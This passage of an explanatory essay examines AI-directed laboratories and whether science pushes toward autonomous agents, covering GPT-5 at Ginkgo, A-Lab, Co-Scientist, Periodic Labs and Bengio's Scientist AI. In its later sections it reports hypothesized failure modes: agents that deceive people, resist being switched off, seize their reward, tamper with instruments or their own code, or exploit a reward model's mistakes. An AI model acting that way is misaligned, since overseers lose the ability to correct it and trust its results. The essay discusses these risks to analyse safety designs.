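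*When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) adds a warning signal. After each experiment, the system checks how badly the best available model fits the data. If the misfit is larger than a correct model would normally produce, the system withdraws its conclusion and reports that its list of models is inadequate. The researchers tested this on simulated data about how the body processes drugs, using three mechanisms left off the list. In each case, the system at first settled on a wrong model and later withdrew it. In a control case where the right model was on the list, it kept its answer.

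The system also reviewed 40 claims of success by A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory. It flagged all four claims that a later manual analysis had judged inconclusive, along with four of the 36 that the analysis had confirmed. Half of its warnings were false alarms, which is acceptable if a warning only prompts a person to recheck the claim. Four inconclusive claims are too few to estimate how often the system would miss such claims elsewhere.

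This check wouldn't catch the mistake about the puck, because a coefficient of 0.20 fits every launch at 2 metres per second perfectly. To catch it, the laboratory would have to run some experiments that are a waste of money according to its calculations, such as a few slow launches. The theory can't determine how many, because it assigns no probability to explanations outside the list.

Language models may be able to choose experiments without a complete list to choose from. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that searched for interventions that change the appearance of cells under a microscope. An agent that revised its hypotheses after seeing experimental results made 53% more discoveries than one that relied only on prior knowledge. Earlier studies had suggested that such agents ignored experimental feedback.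 The result doesn't show that the agent would notice if all its hypotheses were wrong. Agents often failed to notice this in the invented worlds of DiscoverPhysics.

### Late, noisy and partial results

Fang, Zitnik and colleagues write that AI systems in biomedicine will have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback, and plan over days to months. Bayesian experimental design can handle noise by including it in the model of the measurements. For example, test 2 in the table above is a noisier version of test 1. Partial information and delay require more planning.

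A result is often only partly informative because it also depends on something the researchers weren't trying to test. Suppose they want to know whether tumour cells need a certain protein to grow, and they think the probability is 50%. They have a drug that blocks the protein, but it has only a 60% chance of getting into the cells. If the cells stop growing, they needed the protein. If they keep growing, either they didn't need it or the drug never got in, so the probability that they need it falls only from 50% to 29%. The expected information gain is 0.40 bits, compared with 1 bit if the drug were certain to get in.

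Now suppose a cheap dye test can show whether the drug gets in. The dye test alone has zero expected information gain about the protein, so a method that looks only one experiment ahead would never choose it. But running it first raises the total expected information from the two experiments to 0.60 bits, and 40% of the time it lets the researchers skip a pointless growth experiment.

Rainforth and colleagues describe deep adaptive design, a method that addresses this short-sightedness. It trains a neural network on many simulated series of experiments to choose each experiment so that the whole series provides as much information as possible. In a real laboratory, the trained network can then choose the next experiment almost instantly. But its training covers only the hypotheses in the simulator, so it would be no better at handling the magnetic puck.

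Planning ahead matters even more when a step is irreversible. Suppose a laboratory has only one sample, which test 1 would destroy and test 2 would leave intact. If the laboratory runs test 1 first because it scores higher in a one-step calculation, it can no longer run test 2. Running test 2 first would allow it to run both.

Some products also go through several irreversible steps before anyone can measure the final result. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) gives the example of a perovskite solar cell, which manufacturers build in layers. A poor early layer can spoil the cell, but the cell's efficiency can be measured only when it is finished. The paper's algorithm uses measurements taken along the way to predict the final result. It keeps a stock of half-finished samples and repeatedly chooses whether to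 continue with one or start another. Across a wide range of test problems, most of them artificial, it found good solutions faster than an algorithm that used only the final measurement.

If a laboratory has to wait a month for each round of results, it can change course only 12 times a year, however many experiments it runs in each round. A curriculum that advanced one step per round would need more than four years to take 50 steps.

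The laboratory can partly make up for this by running many experiments at once, but it has to choose them all before seeing any results. If it took the highest-rated experiments, many would probably be near-duplicates. McDonald's algorithm avoids this by choosing one experiment, simulating several possible results, and updating its model on each before choosing the next. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed about 1,000 short DNA strands per round to bind to particular molecules. When the results showed that many strands also bound to the wrong molecules, the agents switched to other kinds of structure.

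Some experiments produce no useful result. Of the 261 molecules chosen for quick tests in McDonald's first round, the automated platform attempted to make 79 and succeeded with 40. When a synthesis fails, researchers learn nothing about whether the molecule would have worked as a drug. If a curriculum generator counted that failure as a failed attempt at the problem, it would underestimate the learner's ability because of a fault in the chemistry.

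By the time a result arrives, the learner may also have changed. An agent that keeps training for months may have abandoned the hypothesis an experiment was meant to test, or become good at problems it found difficult when the experiment began. Fang and colleagues propose that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it and review all their hypotheses as evidence accumulates. In this proposal, scientists still choose the experiments.

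## What have AI-directed laboratories achieved so far?

AI systems have been choosing laboratory experiments for about twenty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the practice to Adam, a robot that studied the genes of baker's yeast. Adam stated competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, carried out the experiments, and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. The review calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by completing this cycle on its own. Its successor, Eve, screened chemical compounds for early drug discovery.

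Adam's designers still chose the organism, the kind of hypothesis and the equipment. A laboratory can run for weeks without people while working only on a question that people gave it. How close a laboratory has come to open-ended science depends on who chose the question, who chose and ran the experiments, what counted as success, and whether the results changed the question.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

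The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. Robots mix the ingredients, bake them and measure the products, and each result feeds into the next experiment. In 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days without human help. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and that *Nature* later published a correction.

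The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal's regular layers of atoms scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares the measured pattern with the one calculated for the target compound. This comparison can be scored automatically, but the score can mislead because two different structures can produce almost the same pattern. Suppose two metals alternate regularly in the target compound, while a known compound contains the same metals mixed at random. The two patterns may differ only in a few weak peaks, so a laboratory could make the known compound and mistakenly record it as a new one.

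*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that 36 of the 40 reported successes stand after the 2026 correction and four are inconclusive. So the laboratory had usually made what it set out to make. The correction also narrowed the claim of novelty. X-ray measurements cannot show whether a compound is new, because that depends on what other chemists have already made.

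This would matter a great deal if the score were used for training, because a learner rewarded for matching the patterns of supposedly new compounds could do well by proposing targets that are easy to confuse with known ones. The A-Lab had no reality gap because it measured real samples, but it still lacked a verifier, so people had to work out what the measurements meant.

### One goal and 36,000 mixtures

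OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose a task with a clearer score. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can use each mixture's brightness to measure how much protein it has made.

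GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 different mixtures, along with standards and controls. A program checked that the robots could physically carry out the design. The robots then ran it, and GPT-5 received the measurements and designed the next batch. People set the goal, wrote all of the robots' protocols, and prepared and loaded the ingredients.

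The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, 29,527 of them in the six rounds that the report describes in detail. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

Only part of this improvement came from GPT-5's choices, because people kept changing the conditions:

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
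|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Reformulated several ingredient solutions because the results varied too much |
| 2 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the bacterial extract and the DNA; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and a paper describing the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | Nothing major |
| 6 | 128 | Selected GPT-5's designs using a rubric written by experts |

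Performance jumped in the fourth round, when several things changed at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Smith and colleagues also report no comparison with an ordinary Bayesian optimization program, which could have searched the same mixtures.

The costs give a rough idea of how much GPT-5 and people each contributed. A litre of the previous record mixture cost $1,676, more than 90% of it for bacterial extract and DNA. The published price and yield imply that a litre of the new mixture cost about $1,283. Roughly four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less extract and DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol, not GPT-5, set both amounts, but GPT-5 had to find mixtures that worked well with less. The rest of the drop in cost per gram came from the higher yield, which people had also helped to raise by improving the extract and the DNA.

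The $422 figure also comes from tests that people ran by hand. The robots used shallow wells, where the reaction gets little oxygen. The team retested promising mixtures in 2-millilitre tubes, which let in more oxygen and had been used for the previous record. The winning mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a well, the lowest well yield of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list. The automated measurement was therefore an imperfect proxy for yield in the tubes, even though both were real experiments. The result also carried over only partly to other proteins. When the team tried one of the top mixtures on twelve of them, a sensitive test detected nine and a standard method only six.

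For the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a principal investigator, scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the two rounds when the team ignored scores and picked valid designs at random. This is a small reason for caution about using a language model's opinion to decide which experiments to run.

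GPT-5 widened its own search by suggesting more than 20 new ingredients. The team bought those it could find, and several ended up in the best mixtures. The research question stayed the same throughout, so the work fits what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", meaning research within an accepted framework. Smith and colleagues hope to extend the range of normal science that an AI-directed laboratory can carry out.

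### Proposals for people to test

Google's Co-Scientist, the subject of a 2026 paper in *Nature*, began as a system for proposing research rather than running it. A scientist gives it a research goal, and several AI agents based on Google's Gemini models write hypotheses, review them and compare them in simulated debates. Other agents combine or simplify the winners, and the criticisms from one round guide the next. This loop closely resembles that of a curriculum generator, but the score comes from language models' judgements of the ideas, so a false hypothesis can win every debate.

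Google's researchers asked their AI co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. DeepLearning.AI's *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* reports that experts chose five of the 30 highest-ranked proposals for laboratory testing, and three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells. With only five drugs tested, the true success rate could lie between about 15% and 95%. Because experts chose which drugs to test, it is also hard to say how good the other 25 proposals were. Many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish never become treatments.

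Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it was making Co-Scientist available to individual researchers. In August, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) described an extended version that worked with laboratory equipment. The system wrote recipes for growing single-layer sheets of three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂. The sheets form when hot vapours react and settle on a surface, and the right temperatures and gas flows depend on the reactor. All three materials grew on the first attempt.

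That is an impressive result for a process that usually takes repeated adjustment. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the time to develop a recipe fell from days to minutes. But people still loaded the samples by hand, and the crystals were smaller and less uniform than those from optimized recipes. Schmidgall said it was unknown whether the recipes would work in other laboratories. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. Chemists already knew how to grow all three materials, so the achievement was to adapt existing knowledge to one reactor.

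The same system also looked for a safer way to make an MXene, a layered material that chemists otherwise make with hazardous etching chemicals. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the reactor produced a layered material that resembled the target. Schmidgall and colleagues say they need further experiments to confirm its atomic structure. This caution avoids the A-Lab's mistake, but the search ended without a definite answer.

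The extended Co-Scientist worked more independently when a computer could easily run and score the trials, and most independently when no physical experiment was involved. People led the materials projects. In biology, they collaborated with the system, which predicted from a few images how engineered bacteria would spread at different doses of a chemical. Its predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements. In computer science, it worked alone and found a way of organizing language models that beat six leading models on tests of medical advice.

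OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that, in laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) that about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

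A success rate of 11% would suit a curriculum generator quite well. If every design had the same chance of success, a batch of eight would contain at least one success about 60% of the time, so the learner would often have both successes and failures to compare. Laboratories can test many designs in parallel, and instruments can measure binding, so protein design may be among the easiest laboratory work to turn into training problems. A program could make the problems harder by requiring tighter binding or choosing more difficult targets. But most proteins that bind something have no use, so someone would still have to decide which targets were worth binding.

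### Speed, noise and breakdowns

Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Ginkgo's laboratory averaged about 200 mixtures a day. At the new price, the reaction ingredients for one mixture's four wells cost about ten cents, excluding plates and other supplies. Making experiments smaller can therefore bring the cost of some laboratory trials close to that of computing.

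Waiting for experiments is harder to avoid. GPT-5 went through only six main rounds in six months at Ginkgo's autonomous laboratory, although OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* says that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories remove it. The laboratory increased the number of experiments far more than the number of times GPT-5 could learn from them. Reactions normally took 20 hours, and sometimes up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. The last three rounds together took two months, so the pace improved to about one round every three weeks.

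Laboratory results also vary for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. In the first round, the four copies of a mixture often differed from one another by more than 40% of their average. With that much noise, the difference between two mixtures' averages has a standard error of about 28%, so the final 27% improvement in yield would have been almost impossible to distinguish from noise. GPT-5's laboratory notes described the variation as a problem. People diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and reformulated others that often settled out of solution. These changes reduced the typical variation to 17%.

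Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had serious design flaws, though the team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the automatic checks. In one of the flawed plates, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so none produced any protein.

Xu and colleagues describe a general problem with using a single reward for laboratory work. The reward falls both when the system chooses a poor experiment and when the robot carries out a good one badly, so a low reward doesn't show which of the two to correct. They recommend separately recording what the system told the equipment to do, what the equipment did and what the instruments measured. Laboratories could then exclude badly executed trials before estimating how difficult a problem is, but this requires extra measurements, some of which use up or alter the sample.

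Ordinary breakdowns are another limit. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out in the A-Lab at night, the robots often cannot recover. The system alerts a graduate student, who logs in remotely, checks the cameras and tries to fix the fault. Early on, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

### Nature as a training environment

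In work by Smith and colleagues, GPT-5 read the data from an AI-directed laboratory and designed the next batch of experiments. They say that such a laboratory can now produce enough data for reinforcement learning, but they do not report training a model on their own results. Periodic Labs, founded by Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, wants to train models on experimental results. Fedus helped create ChatGPT, and Cubuk worked on GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted large numbers of stable crystals.

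Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes the launch statement of Periodic, a company that aims to create "an AI scientist". According to the statement, science requires more than intelligence, because new knowledge comes from finding that ideas agree with reality. Periodic intends its laboratories to supply data that exists nowhere else, including results from failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish, and to let its AI systems act on their ideas. One aim is to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures.

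Periodic Labs plans to make nature the reinforcement learning environment, according to *Investing in Periodic Labs* by a16z, a venture capital firm that invested in the company. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* explains that the company's models are to learn from the results of experiments, whereas the method Fedus used at OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a reward model that predicted which answers people would prefer.

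There is a good argument for training AI on the results of physical experiments. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Fedus, gives his view that reward models trained on human preferences are insensitive to correctness. The result of a physical experiment doesn't depend on what people prefer. It also reflects mechanisms that no programmer thought to include, such as the magnetic drag on the puck. And a16z points out that some published measurements of materials are too noisy to train a good predictive model, and that more careful experiments could improve these measurements.

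But reinforcement learning requires a reward, which here has to come from measuring the powder a furnace produces. For some goals, a measurement can serve almost directly as the reward. A superconductor, for example, loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, which a laboratory can measure. Nearly all new powders would fail to superconduct, however, so the learner would have almost no successes to learn from. Periodic would probably need to reward intermediate steps, such as making the intended compound. Checking whether the compound was made requires interpreting X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's claims were challenged over that kind of interpretation.

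Periodic's first model, Neon, deals with this step. The company trained the model, which has about a trillion parameters, on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, and released it in September 2026. Periodic reports that Neon outperformed GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark the company built itself, but nobody else has yet published a test of this. If the result holds up, it shows that a laboratory's data can teach a model to interpret measurements, though not whether rewards from experiments can teach a model to choose better experiments. If Periodic uses a model like Neon to calculate those rewards, the learner will be trained on Neon's reading of the measurements and may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

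The number of trials is also a difficulty. Foster and colleagues' method for language models used 32 attempts for each selected problem. At that rate, Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures would cover about 1,100 problems. That might be enough to improve a model already trained on a lot of chemistry. But most reinforcement learning alternates quickly between attempts and small changes to the model, and if a laboratory returns its results in a few large batches, the model can be changed only a few times. The plan looks most promising for experiments that are small, fast and easy to score, with simulation or old data providing the rest of the training.

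So far, the company has a plan for learning from nature and has itself reported a result on reading X-ray patterns. The superconductors and the AI scientist are still goals.

### Where the questions came from

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built the system that came closest to choosing its own questions by updating Eve with language models and automated reasoning. They had it study baker's yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the team gave the system information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of earlier studies. The system then identified promising biological questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and refined its understanding accordingly.

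GPT-5 chose mixtures for a fixed goal. It could suggest a new ingredient for making a protein, but explaining why the ingredient worked would have served that goal only if the explanation saved money. Eve's new software went further because it could move from one question about yeast to another. Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, says the system generates new scientific knowledge rather than only supporting decisions.

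People still chose the organism, the background knowledge and the laboratory. Ross King, who led the study and also created Adam and Eve, says that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the broader significance of results. Equipment also limits these systems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that existing systems can perform only certain classes of experiment, and generating questions that their robots cannot investigate is of little use.

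Wik's account does not make clear how much the results changed the system's questions. It includes neither the number of experiments nor an example of a surprising result that changed what the system investigated. Refining a hypothesis after an experiment is a substantial achievement, but Adam did that too. Stronger evidence would be a record of an unexpected measurement leading the system to drop its original question and pursue another that independent scientists found worth asking.

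Letting results determine the next measurement is much more common. Xu and colleagues describe how PIXL, an instrument on the Mars rover Perseverance, analyses rock composition as it scans and spends longer on points that look interesting. PIXL's scientists decided beforehand what would count as interesting. The A-Lab and Ginkgo's laboratory adapt similarly, but with more possible next steps.

None of these cases therefore demonstrates a curriculum that generates new research questions from real results. Such a curriculum would have to pose further questions from each result, select those the system could learn from, and improve the system through the work. The Chalmers system appears to pose some further questions from its results, within yeast biology. The published accounts of the laboratory projects do not show any system measuring which questions would teach it most, or improving at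 research by training on its own results. Lila's open-endedness team is aiming at the first of these abilities but has not yet reported laboratory results. In the other cases, systems searched for answers to questions that people had set, sometimes very effectively.

| Case | Who chose the question | Who chose the experiments | Who ran them | How many | What counted as success | Did results change the next question? |
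|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab (2023) | People | Software | Robots | 40 reported successes, of which 36 stand | X-ray pattern matched the target compound | No, only the next recipe |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5, within limits set by people | Robots; people ran the final tube tests | About 36,000 mixtures | Lower cost per gram of protein | No, but GPT-5 asked for new ingredients |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia test | People | Experts, from 30 AI proposals | People | 5 drugs | Drug killed leukaemia cells (3 of 5) | None reported |
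| Extended Co-Scientist, semiconductors | People | AI wrote the recipes | Semi-automated equipment; people loaded the samples | 3 materials, one attempt each | Single-layer material grew (3 of 3) | No |
| OpenAI protein designs | People | GPT-6.2, with specialized models | A laboratory | Designs for 5 targets | Protein bound its target (about 11%) | None reported |
| Chalmers yeast system | AI, within priorities set by people | AI | Eve, an automated laboratory | Not given by Wik | AI judged whether results supported its hypothesis | Partly: AI refined its hypotheses |
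| Periodic Labs | People, for the stated goals | AI, under the company's plan | Automated laboratories, under the plan | No AI-chosen series reported | Agreement with experiment, under the plan | Not yet shown |

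## Does the gap push science toward autonomous agents?

People set nearly all the questions in the laboratory projects so far, even where an AI system chose the experiments and robots ran them. There is an argument that this arrangement will not last:

1. Open-ended science needs a steady supply of new problems.
2. Simulators cannot supply all of them.
3. The rest must come from real results, as those results arrive.
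4. The best way to turn results into new problems is an autonomous agent, an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal without approval of each one.
5. Competition between laboratories will therefore favour autonomous agents.

If this is right, every difficulty in taking curriculum generation beyond simulators is also a reason to build autonomous agents.

### Four abilities in one word

The word "agent" covers at least four abilities: choosing the next experiment, carrying it out, setting the question, and pursuing a goal over months. A system can have one without the others. Ginkgo's robots carried out GPT-5's designs but did not choose the experiments. A Bayesian optimization program chooses experiments but has no equipment to run them, and it stops when the budget runs out. Thomas Sheppard set a new question by analysing diamonds that the company meant to throw away.

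In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, divide agency into affordances (the means to affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. In their terms, choosing a good experiment takes mainly intelligence, carrying it out takes affordances, and pursuing a goal for months takes goal-directedness.

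| Ability | Does science beyond simulators require an AI system to have it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment | Often, because there may be too many options for people to compare |
| Carrying it out | Only where there are more experiments than people can run, and a robot with a fixed protocol may be enough |
| Setting the question | Not while people can keep up with the results |
| Pursuing a goal over months | Not if a research group does it and keeps good records |

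### Who has to supply the problems

Open-ended science needs new problems by definition, but the definition doesn't require a machine to pose them. Scientists already have more questions than their laboratories can test, and language models can add thousands more. An automatic supply of problems matters more when the aim is to train an AI system, because training uses up problems quickly. Hughes and colleagues were arguing about superhuman AI systems of this kind.

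As the magnetic puck example showed, simulators cannot supply every problem, but how much they leave out depends on the field. A climate scientist can work for years on the consequences of known laws, while a biologist studying a new pathogen needs real samples almost from the start.

Some problems therefore have to come from real results. It is less obvious that they have to be found as the results arrive, or by an autonomous agent.

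### The case for letting the system act

The classic case for autonomy is Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which predates today's language models. It replies to Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build "tool" AI. A tool calculates which action would best serve a stated measure and shows the answer to its user, while an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it proposes a route but doesn't drive the car.

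Gwern argued that agents would beat tools economically, because they don't have to wait for people, and would also become more intelligent. A system that can act can choose its own data, and it learns more from well-chosen data. A clinical trial that adapts to its results can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. In some simple problems, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to get the error below ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

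Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose of an antibiotic that stops a bacterium growing, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing evenly spaced doses takes about 1,000 tests. Testing the middle dose and repeating this in whichever half must contain the answer takes only ten.

But those ten tests have to run one after another. If each takes a week, the adaptive method takes ten weeks, while the 1,000 tests could all run side by side in one. A compromise is to test 31 doses at once, find the two neighbouring doses between which growth stops, and test 31 more between them. This takes 62 tests and two weeks. So results do have to guide later experiments, but the experiments can run in batches, and in this case a person could work out the next batch by hand.

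Gwern also points out that data collected by experts lack examples of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A model trained on such data can fail badly as soon as it leaves routine conditions. Random data are no better for hard tasks. A set of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that learned only from those movements could not learn to grip. It has to try something, learn from the outcome and try again. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

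Gwern's shortest argument is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes more. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. AlphaGo could play as many games as its computers had time for, but a laboratory that gets 50 results a year may never have enough data.

The comparison also leaves out the people who use the tool. In a laboratory, the alternative to an agent is a tool plus the scientists and robots that act on its answers, and together they can also choose data, look for holes and try again. Gwern's examples are good evidence that learning goes faster when somebody or something acts on what has been learned so far, but much weaker evidence that a single system must predict, choose and act.

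### Choosing experiments without pursuing a goal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a combination of this kind. They fear that a capable agent trained to maximize a reward would learn to deceive people, protect itself from being switched off, or seize control of the reward. Their alternative, called Scientist AI, has one component that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

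Its research cycle is a form of Bayesian experimental design. The system considers many theories at once and weights each by its probability given the data. A separate network proposes experiments, favouring those with a high expected information gain. The system then estimates whether each experiment would cause harm and rejects the dangerous ones. People run or simulate the remaining experiments and add the results to the data.

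There are far too many possible experiments to score one by one. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the proposing network to pick informative experiments more often than uninformative ones, which gives a varied selection instead of a single favourite. To score the candidates quickly, another network would learn to estimate information gain from imagined experiments. For each training example, the system picks an experiment, draws a theory, draws a result on the assumption that the theory is true, and calculates

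log₂ [P(result if the theory is true) / P(result overall)]

For example, the earlier test for whether a bacterium pumps an antibiotic out or breaks it down came out positive 90% of the time under the first hypothesis and 50% of the time overall. If the system draws the first hypothesis, nine in ten imagined results will be positive and score log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. The tenth will be negative and score log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, which is the test's expected information gain. A network that learns to predict this average can therefore estimate the value of the experiment before anyone runs it.

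The theories don't have to come from a human-written list, so magnetic drag could turn up among the explanations for the puck. But Scientist AI favours short theories, halving a theory's initial probability for every additional bit in its description. Bengio and colleagues count this as a safety feature, because a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to describe the agenda, and ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable. The same penalty applies to true theories that happen to be complicated. Ten independent results that are each twice as probable under the longer theory would cancel a ten-bit penalty, but the system has to generate the theory before it can look for such results.

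A system that values information might also try to get it by tampering with the instruments or its own code. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such actions from the permitted experiments. They would also have the system reason about a hypothetical world in which its computations are outside the experiment, so that no plan could involve changing them.

So Scientist AI has only one of the four abilities, choosing experiments. People carry them out and decide what to study. The system can't pursue anything for months because it keeps no memory between queries, and two identical queries get identical answers.

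However, Bengio and colleagues note that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into its next query would turn it into an agent. A laboratory could do this by having robots run the proposed experiments and a short program return the results to the predictor. The combined system would then take many steps toward reducing uncertainty without anyone's approval, even though the predictor itself had no goal.

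### Learning from results without a reward for them

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set stricter rules for training the predictor. Training must be "consequence-invariant", which means that a prediction's consequences must not affect the predictor's reward or which version of it developers choose. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, plays for Brazil, and throws the game. A predictor rewarded when its predictions turn out right would have a similar incentive to make them come true.

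The predictor can still learn from experimental results. Developers add them to the dataset as ordinary observations and use the larger dataset in a later training run. The current run doesn't include these results, so it doesn't reward the predictor for influencing which data people will collect.

This would rule out Periodic Labs' plan to make nature the reinforcement learning environment. It would also rule out the usual kind of curriculum generation with real experiments, because the learner's reward there depends on the results of its own actions. The loss may be small where results come slowly. GPT-5 received Ginkgo's results in six main rounds over six months, and developers could have retrained a predictor between rounds if retraining took days rather than months. In computational research, where results arrive every few minutes, stopping to retrain would be a serious handicap.

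Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When all possible predictors are grouped by training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that C is small, because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

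The proof depends on those two arguments being sound. The design also depends on sorting all the training text into established facts and records of who claimed what, and the paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of an agent built around the predictor. A robot laboratory that ran the predictor's experiments automatically would need its own safety argument.

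*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that actively seeking information is the best way to do science, so Bengio's team would always be behind laboratories that let their systems explore. It adds that nobody can tell a cause from a correlation without taking actions or making assumptions about causes. If patients who take a drug recover more often, for instance, the drug may work, or healthier patients may be more likely to take it. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to come by, such as that causes generally precede effects. The critic answered that this assumption doesn't solve much.

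The critic is right that science needs interventions. But a randomized trial separates the drug's effect from the patients' health no matter who runs it, and Scientist AI's research cycle includes experiments run by people. The objection would hold against a predictor that learned only from passive records. The claim that Bengio's team would fall behind is harder to answer, because it depends on how much keeping people in the cycle slows it down.

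### What human approval costs

Suppose that as soon as each result arrives, a scientist spends four hours reviewing it and approving the next experiment.

| Length of one experiment | Length with the review | Increase | Experiments a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes | 25 times as long | 52,560 → 2,102 |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 5 times as long | 8,760 → 1,752 |
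| 1 day | 28 hours | 17% | 365 → 313 |
| 1 week | 7 days 4 hours | 2% | 52 → 51 |
| 30 days | 30 days 4 hours | 0.6% | 12 → 12 |

Gwern's economic argument relies on the same arithmetic, known in computing as Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In the table, the reviewer accounts for 96% of the time in each round of ten-minute experiments but about 2% in each round of week-long ones.

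Real reviewers also work limited hours. If a week-long experiment produces its result at five on Friday afternoon and the review starts at nine on Monday, waiting and reviewing add 68 hours, or 40% of the experiment's length. The laboratory can avoid most of this delay by approving in advance a plan that covers the likely results.

Approval takes up a larger share of an experiment's time as laboratories get faster. If new robots cut an experiment from a week to a day, a four-hour review goes from 2% to 17% of the experiment's length, which gives the laboratory a stronger reason to skip it.

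When thousands of experiments run in parallel, the limit is human attention rather than delay. Ginkgo tested roughly 36,000 mixtures, and a four-hour review of each would have taken 144,000 hours, or about 72 years of full-time work. Spending four hours on each of the 480 plates described in detail would have taken 1,920 hours, about one person's working year. Spending four hours on each of the six main rounds would have taken only 24 hours, but that is less than three seconds per mixture. A person can still check the reasoning behind a round, the range of ingredients and the safety limits, but not the individual experiments.

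Comparing costs leads to the same conclusion. At $100 an hour, a four-hour review costs $400. That is less than 1% of the cost of a $50,000 animal study, but about 4,000 times the cost of the reaction ingredients for one of Ginkgo's mixtures.

Large numbers of small experiments therefore require some autonomy. By the definition above, a system that runs thousands of them after a single approval is an autonomous agent until the round ends. People can still limit its freedom by fixing the goal, the permitted materials and the budget beforehand. They could also use a harm estimate like Scientist AI's to choose which experiments to review. If it flagged 1% of Ginkgo's mixtures, reviewing those would take 1,440 hours.

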